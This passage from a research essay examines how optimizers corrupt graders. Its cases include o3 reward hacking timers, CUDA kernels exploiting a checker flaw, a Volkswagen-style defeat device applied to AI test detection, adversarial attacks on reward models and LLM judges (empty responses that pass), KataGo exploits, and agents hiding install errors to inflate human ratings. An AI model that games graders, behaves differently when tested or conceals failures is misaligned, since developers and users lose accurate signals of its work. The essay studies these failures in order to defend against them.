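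METR found reward hacking of any kind, not only with timers, in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and on one of those problems o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests that o3 could bypass the scoring more easily on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function, but adds that the tasks may also be harder and that the software around the model differed. Visible scoring code would make cheating easier and harder tasks would make honest success more difficult, so either would favour cheating, and these figures can't separate the two effects.

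Physical scores can make cheating easier to detect because some values are impossible. Real hardware needs some time to do real work, so a time near zero is suspicious. METR searched RE-Bench for abnormally high scores and then read those runs. Many HCAST tasks only pass or fail, so a false pass gets the same score as a real one, and METR had another AI model read the transcripts instead. When METR tried both methods on one set of runs by an earlier model, both found the same two cases of reward hacking, the model reading transcripts found two more, and the search for high scores found one more. METR concludes that its counts may be serious underestimates. The search for high scores would also have missed an optimizer that cheated only enough to produce a believable speed-up.

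A second timing case shows that a score can be wrong even when the clock is right. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", which combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster GPU programs. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, reported the company's claim of speeds 10 to 100 times those of ordinary versions, but also that a Twitter user had found some results to be bogus. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces a statement in which the company acknowledged that some of the programs had used a memory flaw in the scoring software to escape the check that their answers were correct. The company apologized and made its evaluation more robust.

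A program that skips the work finishes sooner, so the timer may well have been accurate. But the score was meant to show how quickly a program does the job correctly, so it also depended on an automatic checker. The checker's corruption cost was the effort of finding one flaw, which then worked on several problems. Condition 1 held for running time but failed for the combined score. KernelBench, the benchmark in question, had further flaws. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) gives examples of programs that passed KernelBench's checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

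Condition 4 proved useful later because stored programs don't change. The public archive from Sakana AI's project holds about 30,000 of them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), a later comparison, applied a filter that readers of the original announcement didn't have. It reviewed the fastest supposedly correct program for each of 59 problems without running it. If the program gamed the benchmark, or used only the standard library it was supposed to beat, the reviewers rejected it and went on to the next fastest.

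### An emissions test that software could recognize

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their laboratory tests without anyone altering a reading. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts the case, which the US Environmental Protection Agency brought in 2015. Software in the cars detected when they were on a dynamometer, the rollers that laboratories use for emissions tests, and changed the engine's settings to reduce emissions. On the road, the cars emitted substantially more.

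Conditions 1 and 2 held in the laboratory, because the exhaust caused the reading and the engine had to emit little to get a low one. Condition 4 failed, because the official measurement came only at times the software could recognize. Suppose a car runs for 5,000 hours, the test takes twenty minutes, and each hour on the clean setting costs one unit of fuel or performance. Honest compliance costs 5,000 units, while complying only during the test costs a third of a unit, plus software that the maker writes once for the whole fleet. If the test could come at any hour and looked like ordinary driving, the cheapest way to pass would be to run clean all the time. The corruption cost would then rise to the honest cost, even with the same instruments.

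A team at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, in a study that the International Council on Clean Transportation commissioned. The independent measurement described in condition 3 had been possible all along, but the score that let the cars onto the market did not include it.

Ferrara applies the legal term for such software, "defeat device", to AI systems. The definition has three parts: a way to distinguish tests from ordinary use, a concealed change in behaviour that depends on it, and a better result in tests than in use. He cites a 2025 experiment by Needham and others in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished evaluations from ordinary use with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently in it, but the Volkswagen case suggests that an unannounced repeat measurement loses much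 of its value if the optimizer can tell that it is a test.

### An evolved circuit that picked up a radio signal

In the cases so far, software stood between the outcome and the score. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution* describes a failure in the physical link itself. Layzell ran an evolutionary search for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal at that frequency. The search built each candidate from ten transistors on a real circuit board and scored its measured output. The score rewarded a steady frequency near the target frequency. It also rewarded amplitude, even for pure noise, because the search had failed to get started in preliminary attempts without that reward.

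Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. These circuits seemed to have amplified radio waves from nearby computers, using the circuit board's tracks as an aerial.

No one had tampered with the sensor or the record, and a real voltage caused every reading. Condition 1 still failed, because the voltage came from outside the circuit under test. Condition 2 held but gave no protection. A physical cause of the right size protects a measurement only if the optimizer has to provide it, and here the laboratory's own computers supplied the necessary signal at a suitable frequency. To get the false score, the search needed only an amplifier and an aerial, and the reward for amplitude had already pushed it towards amplifiers.

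The score also used only two milliseconds of each circuit's output, and the borrowed signals were steady enough over that time to pass. A longer or later measurement might have caught them, as the oscilloscope did. But even an oscilloscope may not be independent of the circuit it is checking. In Layzell's earlier experiments, some circuits had evolved to use the instrument as a path to ground, and stopped working when he unplugged it. Condition 3 therefore requires both that the instruments don't share errors and that the outcome doesn't depend on them.

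The experiment is small, and the researchers inferred the radio explanation from how the circuits behaved, but it is good evidence that physical measurement alone doesn't make a score safe. The search found an unintended cause of a high reading even though it had no model of radio, laboratories or its own score.

### Detecting tampering from disagreement

To fake an outcome that several instruments measure, an optimizer has to make them agree. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies whether this helps to catch an AI system that falsifies several measurements at once. In its example, two cameras watch a diamond in a vault. If the AI hacks only one camera, the footage from the two is inconsistent. If a theft fails without any hacking, both cameras show the same thing. Failed tampering may therefore leave a kind of evidence that failure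 without tampering doesn't.

They built four datasets to test the idea. In the simplest, each example is a short program in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements then report the hardness of the contents, their shine, and whether the word "Diamond" appears in a printed description. In a fake positive, the diamond is gone but all three measurements still indicate that it is there. The developers know the truth only for a set of easy examples without tampering, and have to detect the fake positives among harder ones.

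Their methods start from a language model that has learned to predict the measurements. One method trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity to recognize cases where the measurements disagree. The researchers hope it will also respond to successful tampering, where the measurements agree for the wrong reason. They scored each method by how often it ranked a real positive above a fake one. Four methods beat simple baselines on the diamond programs, although the paper contains inconsistent statements about how close they came to a classifier trained on the truth. On stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors, the disagreement method did best but was far from perfect. It gave a smaller improvement on a set of edited texts. No method clearly beat the baselines on the fourth dataset, of wrong programs that pass their tests.

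In the last two datasets, failed attempts don't leave strong evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues aren't sure whether this explains the poor results or whether the methods have a deeper weakness. They also used fixed examples, none of which were optimized to evade the detectors, so the results are only limited evidence of how hard the detectors are to corrupt. A detector that reads a network's internal activity is also a represented grader, and an optimizer that has to satisfy it may learn what satisfies it.

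Later research has looked for the same kind of abnormality in other settings, with uneven results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. They fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy, correct answers and tested them on harder questions. No detector worked across all models and tasks. One of the better ones averaged 0.94 on a model from Mistral and 0.79 on one from Meta, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. For the Meta model, average scores outside arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were near chance. Detection became harder on most tasks when the researchers used many names instead of two, which suggests that earlier detectors had partly been detecting a name.

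A more recent approach looks for the act of tampering itself, which is closer to checking the seals on an instrument than to comparing its readings with those of another. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that rewrite their own harness, the code through which a model works. One change to a harness may involve many edits across several files, and there are no reliable labels for which edits are tampering. The study therefore plants edits that violate a stated obligation, modelled on real cases from such agents. It pairs each with a harmless edit that has the same apparent purpose in the same place, so that an auditor can't succeed just by recognizing the style of the AI model that wrote the edits.

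### An incorruptible reading of the wrong quantity

An instrument can meet all four conditions and still be a poor grader. Roger and colleagues mention websites that measure how long users stay because they can't measure satisfaction directly. If a designer makes a site hard to leave, users really do stay longer, and the clock reports this correctly. As a score for time spent, the reading is very hard to corrupt. As a score for satisfaction, it is very easy to corrupt. It helps to separate two errors:

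score − purpose = (score − quantity measured) + (quantity measured − purpose).

Corruptibility, in the narrow sense that applies to instruments, concerns the first bracket, while validity concerns the second. Suppose an optimizer designs a footbridge in thin, unpainted steel that will carry its test load this year but rust through in fifteen years. The strain gauges are accurate, and ten more gauges or a repeat of the test next week would give the same result. Agreement among instruments is evidence against corruption, but not of validity when they all measure the same wrong quantity. Condition 4 helps only if someone eventually measures whether the bridge can still carry people after years of weather.

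Ferrara similarly distinguishes a test's stated criterion from its intended one. Volkswagen's cars met the stated limit in the laboratory but defeated its purpose, which was to control emissions in use. The case also shows that a measurement's validity can change. Laboratory readings may have been a fair guide to road emissions for cars without the software, but not for cars that had it. An optimizer can widen the gap between what is measured and what the measurement is meant to track, even when the readings themselves are accurate.

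This matters when developers consider replacing an opinion with an instrument. An engineer who reads a bridge design can ask about things a strain gauge doesn't measure, such as paint. The gauge's reading may be harder to corrupt than the engineer's opinion and still be a worse guide to whether the bridge is good. Some work can hardly be measured with instruments at all. METR points out that research on making AI more capable has fairly robust measures, such as a model's error or a program's running time, and that research on making AI safe has fewer. Even for running time, METR's own speed test didn't protect the measurement well enough.

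### What a fair comparison requires

A claim that a grader is as hard to corrupt as physical measurement should state a purpose, a range of scores and what the optimizer can reach. It should also compare the two with equally good protection for their records and software. Every instrument in these cases could be corrupted, so the standard can't be that corruption is impossible. But matching just any instrument in use is too weak a standard, because a grader could meet it by matching a timer that o3 defeated with a little code.

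On those terms, a rater or a reward model matches a physical measurement if misleading it is at least as hard, at every score in the range, as physically faking the reading of an instrument that meets all four conditions. That instrument must be in use while the score can still change and must measure something close to the purpose. A represented grader can meet this standard without working like an instrument. For example, falsely claiming that a bridge can carry fifty tonnes takes more than writing the words if the claim must come with calculations that a second engineer checks independently, and if someone will later load the bridge without warning.

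## How learned reward models are exploited, and at what cost

A learned reward model is a fixed function that maps text to a number. No physical law ties that number to the outcome the text describes, so the score depends on how the function behaves on text the model's developers never checked.

### From a thin sample to an overrated answer

Developers fit the reward model on tens of thousands of comparisons, a very small sample of what a language model could write. Its scores are roughly right for answers like those in the sample, but it has to extrapolate for the rest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, although extra text stops helping at some point. Wang and colleagues, in their survey, call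 such traits "survivor features" because they survive when training compresses a complicated preference into one number.

Optimization moves the policy towards answers that the reward model's training data hardly covers. The reward model underrates some of these answers and overrates others. Even if these errors cancel on average, training makes high-scoring answers more frequent, so it selects for the overrated ones.

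For this reason, a low average error on the training data puts only a weak limit on the damage. Suppose that quality and score both run from 0 to 1, and that the average size of the error on the starting model's answers is ε. If optimization multiplies the probability of any answer by at most M, then

average error after optimization ≤ M × ε.

Best-of-n sampling can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. With ε = 0.01, the average error is therefore at most 0.16 for the best of 16 answers. For the best of 100, the bound is 1, which rules out nothing. Reinforcement learning without a penalty has no fixed limit M on how much it can multiply an answer's probability.

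The actual damage can come close to this bound. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one kind of worthless answer, which makes up 1% of the starting model's output and gets a perfect score. The reward model's average error on that output is 0.01, and it ranks at least 98% of randomly drawn pairs correctly. Yet a policy that writes only this kind of answer can have a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the starting model.

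### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can be optimized before this happens. Collecting enough human preferences would have cost too much, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They optimized a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold reward model.

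The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficient α sets how much early optimization improves quality, and β sets how quickly further optimization reverses that gain. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at the best of 100 answers, for instance, quality would return to its starting level at roughly the best of 5 million. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted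 results up to n = 60,000.

Since independent Gaussian noise can't make quality fall, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers outside the reward model's training distribution, where features such as length no longer correlate with quality.

Larger reward models could be optimized further before the gold score began to fall. In the reinforcement learning runs, β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. Because the peak depends exponentially on α/β, a modest reduction in β can delay it a great deal. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 1/2, the gold score peaks at 1.4 after 7.4 nats. With β = 1/3, it peaks at 2.5 after 55 nats. However, β fell roughly logarithmically with parameter count, so each equal reduction required multiplying the number of parameters. More training data also helped, once there were about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, the reward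 models did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between the reward model's score and the gold score. It is mildly reassuring that the larger policy did not exploit the reward model much sooner, but the comparison covers only two small policies. The researchers also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

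In the same experiment, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score, because some of its changes to the policy were unrelated to the reward. The number of nats needed to exploit a reward model can therefore be compared only between runs that use the same method.

The main weakness of the experiment is that its gold reward was a learned model. The curves describe the loss between one reward model and another and leave out any loss between the gold model and what people want. Reward models tend to share errors, and the experiment would have counted any error shared by the gold model and the smaller one as quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) instead measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to human-written ones. It studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons,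 without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. That extends the pattern to another kind of training, but GPT-4 is also a learned stand-in for human judgment.

### Training a model to find the errors

The policies in those experiments found the reward model's errors by accident, on the way to a higher score. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to look for them. Its reward was

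score from the target − λ × score from a second reward model,

with λ usually above 1, and the policy received it only for answers that the target rated above its average for ordinary answers. The formula favours answers on which the two models disagree sharply, and such answers are likely to be bad ones that the target overrates.

The researchers attacked three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters, starting from a policy with only 8 billion. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the adversarial answer to an ordinary one and a judge preferred the ordinary one. Human judges, who did not know which method had produced which answer, put the success rates at 100%, 83% and 79%. When the researchers instead trained a policy on the target's score for three times the best number of steps, the rates were between 18% and 24%. Ordinary optimization therefore finds far fewer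 errors than a search designed to find them, but even the largest of these models has such errors.

A large Llama model confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter target, while human judges confirmed 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers may also fool AI judges. An experiment that uses an AI judge as its gold reward may therefore miss much of the damage.

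They also used the attacks to make the reward model harder to exploit. They added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an adversarial one, and retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds, a fresh attack of the same kind no longer succeeded, and a policy trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with the original. Yet accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so two reward models can score almost the same on an ordinary test even when one is far easier to exploit.

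In the paper, each attack on a reward model with 8 billion parameters took about 192 hours on an A100 GPU. That is six times the 32 hours needed to fit the reward model, not counting the compute used for the underlying language model. But training an ordinary policy, which the reward model was built to supervise, also took 192 hours, so any optimizer with enough compute for normal training has enough for the attack. The whole process took 672 hours with the defense, compared with 224 without it.

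### Judges that pass an answer with no content

Some developers instruct a language model to act as a judge instead of fitting it to comparisons. Such a judge can have a serious weakness even when it has the correct answer to compare with, which should make judging easiest. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report finding this weakness after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had begun to write responses of fewer than 30 tokens that contained no reasoning and no answer, and the judge kept passing them.

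The researchers then tested ten such empty responses on a range of judges, using five sets of questions. The table shows how often each judge passed them on one set, which covered many school and university subjects.

| Judge | Average over ten empty responses | Most effective empty response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 66% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 51% | 71% |
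| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 9% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 29% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 | 0.7% | 4.1% |

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates varied with the set of questions. On another set, o1 passed one of the responses 11% of the time. Larger judges were often worse, as with the two Qwen models. Asking a judge to reason first, or taking a majority vote of several of its verdicts, did not reliably help.

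The effort needed to corrupt the judge this way doesn't depend on how difficult the question is. With the larger Qwen judge, an optimizer gains by giving the most effective empty response to any question where its honest answers would pass less than about 70% of the time.

Targeted training again removed most of the weakness. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The two judges trained on this mixture almost never passed the empty responses on most question sets, though the larger one still passed some of them about 5% of the time on one set. None of the added fragments matched the ten empty responses used in the test, so the defence generalized beyond its training data. The smaller judge also agreed closely with human graders on normal answers, scoring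 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. But the test responses came from a fixed list, and nobody trained a new policy to find responses the improved judges would still accept.

### When acceptance rises and correctness collapses

A policy can learn to exploit a grader so thoroughly that almost every answer the grader accepts is wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) demonstrated this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* with a checker that they designed to look only at the last two digits of an answer. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. They first fine-tuned a small language model on examples, of which 30% were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% were answers that the checker would reject. They then trained it on the checker's verdicts for 20 rounds. By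 the end, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

This is worse than the calculation in nats would suggest. If training had raised the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, about half of the accepted answers would have remained correct, as in the starting mixture. But a network's parameters affect many answers at once, so an update that favours one accepted answer also favours others like it. Moya and colleagues write correctness as p(1 − q), where p is the share of answers accepted and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Over a short stretch of training, correctness falls if

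p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p).

They show that false passes themselves push q up. This push is stronger the larger q already is, provided the network's responses to an update stay the same, so hacking can reinforce itself. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the starting point. In a simpler simulated problem, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when half were wrong. The 30% case has the shape of an overoptimization curve, although its grader was a fixed rule.

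The developers of such a system couldn't have seen the collapse in their training data, because the checker gives an accepted error and a correct answer the same verdict. Moya and colleagues prove that the full record of training, including every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient, has the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. No monitor can therefore tell the two situations apart without outside information about correctness. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, the final model got 95.2% right.

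The experiment shows what can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The model was tiny, the researchers built the flaw into the checker, and they taught the model to exploit it before reinforcement learning began. The checker was a fixed program, not a learned model. But the theorem doesn't depend on these details. It applies to any pass/fail grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

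*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a less artificial case, from several months of running AI systems that rewrite their own prompts. In one contract-review task, an AI judge checked whether a system's reasons for flagging a clause matched those of a human reviewer. The optimizer rewrote the system's prompt so that its explanations used vocabulary the judge was more likely to pass. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no better at finding defective clauses. The optimizer made only small edits to a prompt, without changing any network's parameters, and runs in the project typically lasted about five rounds.

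Wahi's figures come from single runs on sets of 9 to 100 cases, and Wahi, the sole author, both built the systems and described their failures, so the exact size of the jump deserves little weight. The report is more useful as evidence that an exploit can arise without anyone planting it. The optimizer found this one during ordinary commercial work, because matching the judge's vocabulary was easier than improving the review.

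### The price of beating a Go program

Research on the board game Go gives the clearest figures for how much computation an attack takes, because the amount used by both sides is known. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a network that scores positions by the chance of winning, and it searches ahead before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo, whose own training had taken the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one V100 GPU. These attackers made only legal moves and could query KataGo's network, but they had no access to its parameters.

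Amateurs could beat the attackers at Go, but the attackers beat KataGo by steering it into positions that it misjudged. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it lost a large group of stones. KataGo's value network was acting as a grader, and the attackers had led it into positions where its scores were meaningless.

KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked the improved program and tested two further defences of their own. In the table, search is the number of positions KataGo examines per move. At 4,096 positions, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

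| Version of KataGo | KataGo's search | Attacker's compute as a share of KataGo's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | None | 0.13% | 99.9% |
| With a rule that blocks the first exploit | 4,096 | 14% | 96% |
| Trained on positions from known attacks, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | Under 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |

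If the compute used to train KataGo roughly measures what it takes to play honestly at its level, the attack on the patched program took about a seventh as much. When KataGo played without search, the exploit took less than 1/700 as much. More search made KataGo harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness. The attacker trained with 14% of KataGo's compute still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

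Each defence worked against the attacks it was trained on. After the developers started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions typical of the exploit, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a later version that used a little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute of its original training, and it won 47% of games against the same network searching with 4,096 visits per move. Each percentage point of win rate now took more compute than before the defence. The researchers thought it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, KataGo would take too much compute to exploit.

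Tseng and colleagues' results count against that hope, at least for the amounts of training they tried. Their nine-round defence produced a program that beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions still beat it. They also replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, and the same family of attacks beat that too. Most of the new exploits were variants of the old one. People could hardly tell the variants apart and found them no harder to defend against, but the network had apparently learned each one separately.

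An exploit also takes much less effort to use than to find. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games, learned the method, and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without help from a computer. The thousands of GPU-days thus went into finding the exploit, and once one optimizer has found it, others can reuse it and skip most of that computation.

### How the price grows with size and defence

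Language models show a similar pattern. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) varied the compute available to attackers and to defenders, who used adversarial training. Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's compute. On a spam-filtering task, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more compute to keep the same success rate, but less than twice as much.

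Suppose, for illustration, that the cost of an attack grows with the square root of what the developer spends on defence. A developer who spends 100 times as much then makes the attack only ten times as expensive, so an attack that used to cost 10% as much as the defence now costs 1%. No fixed sum would buy a successful attack against every possible defence, because developers can always spend more. But as they do, the attack gets cheaper relative to the defence, and making it cost more than honest work may be very expensive.

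In the same study, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and larger models often generalized their defences better to a new kind of attack. Without adversarial training, though, a larger model was only sometimes more robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports a related result for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests. It compared Qwen models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that attacking a larger model took more computing, without an equal gain in robustness. One likely reason is that each attempt takes more computing on a larger network, even if the attacker needs no more attempts, and that protection lasts only until computing gets cheaper.

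These studies concern spam filters and refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. Gao and colleagues' curves are more direct evidence and more favourable to larger reward models, which withstood more optimization. But in Zhao and colleagues' tests of AI judges, larger models were often easier to fool. The two findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues fitted all their reward models to the same task, whereas Zhao and colleagues mostly tested general-purpose models not trained as graders.

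### Is there a low ceiling?

Strictly speaking, the effort needed to corrupt any frozen reward model is bounded, because the model reads texts of limited length and a finite search can find the highest-scoring bad answer among them. The important question is whether this bound is higher than the effort needed to produce an honest answer.

There are good reasons to expect that exploiting a learned reward model takes little effort. A frozen network gives the same text the same score every time, and unlike a human rater, it doesn't tire or become suspicious. A failed attempt uses only compute, and training runs query the model constantly anyway. An exploit may also work on many prompts, as the empty responses did, which spreads the effort of finding it over every task where the optimizer uses it. The maximum effort required also doesn't rise when tasks get harder.

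The successful defences required little effort. Two rounds of adversarial training stopped Bukharin and colleagues' attack, and 20,000 sentence fragments largely stopped the empty responses. A policy in ordinary training also exploits a reward model less efficiently than one built to attack it, and developers can stop training before the peak, so a reward model may only need to withstand a limited amount of search.

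The disagreement is about whether a defence still works against a new search that adapts to it. Bukharin and colleagues ran a fresh search after each round, which is a much harder test than a fixed list. But they used the same attack method each time, and that method relies on two reward models and can't find answers that both overrate. In Go, programs that had learned to beat every known attacker still lost to new ones. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been unusually easy to defend, since the rules are exact, an attacker has few possible moves, and the program was already far better than any human. One could reply that an opponent in Go can set a trap over hundreds of moves, while a reward model scores a finished text once. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

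On balance, the evidence suggests that developers can make reward models substantially harder to exploit, but that exploiting them on hard tasks still takes much less effort than doing the task honestly. Evidence from reward models directly supports the first claim. The second relies more on evidence from Go, because no one has published an equally persistent series of attacks and defences on a reward model.

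### A frozen reward model against the four conditions

The first of the four conditions for physical measurement was that the outcome must cause the reading, through a law that the optimizer cannot change. A frozen reward model meets the second part of this condition if the optimizer can only write text, because text cannot alter the network. But when the text describes something else, such as a bridge, the description causes the score, rather than the bridge itself. A poem is itself the outcome, so it does cause the score, but the score may still respond to features that have little to do with the poem's quality.

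The second condition is that a large false reading requires a physical cause of similar size. This is the condition reward models most clearly fail. A response of a few tokens was enough to turn a fail into a pass, and the size of a false score has no fixed relation to the effort needed to produce it. Adversarial training removes particular shortcuts, but it doesn't make the remaining ones harder to exploit in proportion to the score they bring.

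The third condition, repetition by independent instruments, can be partly met. The second instrument has to be a different model, since a frozen model repeats its own errors. Bukharin and colleagues found that attacks on one reward model transferred weakly or not at all to the others, which suggests that a second model could add real protection if its score counted. But the empty responses that Zhao and colleagues tested fooled judges from several developers. In Go, an attacker trained only on KataGo won 6.1% and 3.5% of its games against two other strong programs, but human players have since adapted the method to beat both. A second model that resists an attack aimed at the first may therefore still be fooled by an optimizer that can adapt the attack, or that trains on both scores at once.

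The fourth condition requires the outcome to persist, so that someone can measure it again. Stored text doesn't change, so a developer can grade last year's answers again with a better reward model. Grading them again with the same frozen model doesn't help, because it will give the same scores. A frozen reward model is like an emissions test that follows the same known schedule every time, and an optimizer goes through that test millions of times during training.

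## How human raters are exploited, and at what cost

Unlike a frozen reward model, a human rater can notice a trick and mark down the next answer that uses it. But raters often see only part of an outcome and have little time to judge it. They also share biases, and flattery or a persuasive argument can sway them. An optimizer can exploit these weaknesses without understanding people, because training reinforces whatever the raters liked.

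### When the rater sees only part of the outcome

AI agents do much of their work in software tools or on web pages that the user never opens. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models how people rate such work. The rater sees some observations, such as a log, and forms a belief about the events behind them. The rating is based on the apparent value, which is the average true value of the events that could have produced those observations, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is.

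Training on these ratings maximizes the apparent value, which an optimizer can raise by making the rater overestimate the result more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues define a failure of each kind by comparing the trained policy with the truly best policy. The trained policy shows deceptive inflation if the rater overestimates it more, on average, than the best policy and it looks better. It shows overjustification if the rater underestimates it less than the best policy but its true value is lower. Suppose the best policy doesn't look best to the rater, and training finds a worse one that does. Lang and colleagues prove that the trained policy must then show at least one of these failures, provided that the same events always produce the same observations.

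Scott Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrates both ideas in an interview with Filan (*RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*) using the example of a child who has to clean the house but would rather play. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see it is overjustification, because it slows the cleaning and interrupts the parents' television.

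In one of the paper's worked examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 point and CUDA another 10, while a failed attempt costs 5. The agent can add a few characters to its command to suppress error messages. If it hides a failure in this way, the loss is 5 + r, where r stands for how much the user minds the concealment. When the log reports the driver and nothing else, the agent may have stopped there, which is worth 1, or it may have hidden a failure, which is worth −4 − r. If the rater gives the hidden failure a probability h, the silent log has an apparent value of

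1 − h(5 + r).

An open failure is worth −4, so hiding a failure scores better whenever h is below 5/(5 + r). In one example, r is 5, the installation succeeds half the time, and the rater puts h at 0.2.

| Policy | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 5 | 1 |
| Install the driver and stop | −1 | 1 |

Training picks the policy that hides errors, which appears to be 1.5 points better than honest logging but is actually 2.5 points worse. Each time the installation fails, the rater values the result at −1, although its true value is −9.

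A more suspicious rater removes the incentive to hide failures, because once h is above 0.5 the rater scores a silent log below an open failure. But suspicion can also push the agent into attempts it shouldn't make. If the installation succeeds only one time in five, the agent ought to install the driver and stop, which is worth 1, while trying CUDA with honest logging is worth −1 on average. Stopping leaves a silent log, however, and a rater with h at 0.6 values that log at −5, so the agent learns to attempt CUDA just to have something to show, which is called overjustification. Filan compares it to costly signalling, and Emmons replies that the burden falls on a different party. In Spence's model the worker bears it, whereas here the user does and the agent's score only rises.

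An agent can hide a trivial error or a disastrous one with the same few characters, so a larger false score takes no more effort to obtain. Only the rater's suspicion protects the rating. Lang and colleagues note that a rater who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it would be right on average even without seeing anything. They consider this unrealistic, and training makes it more so because each update changes the policy the rater would have to know.

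They also simulated training that accounts for the rater's limited view. In three of four cases, it found the best policy and ordinary training did not. This method requires knowing what the rater believes after seeing each log, and even then the ratings may not be enough to determine what the rater wants.

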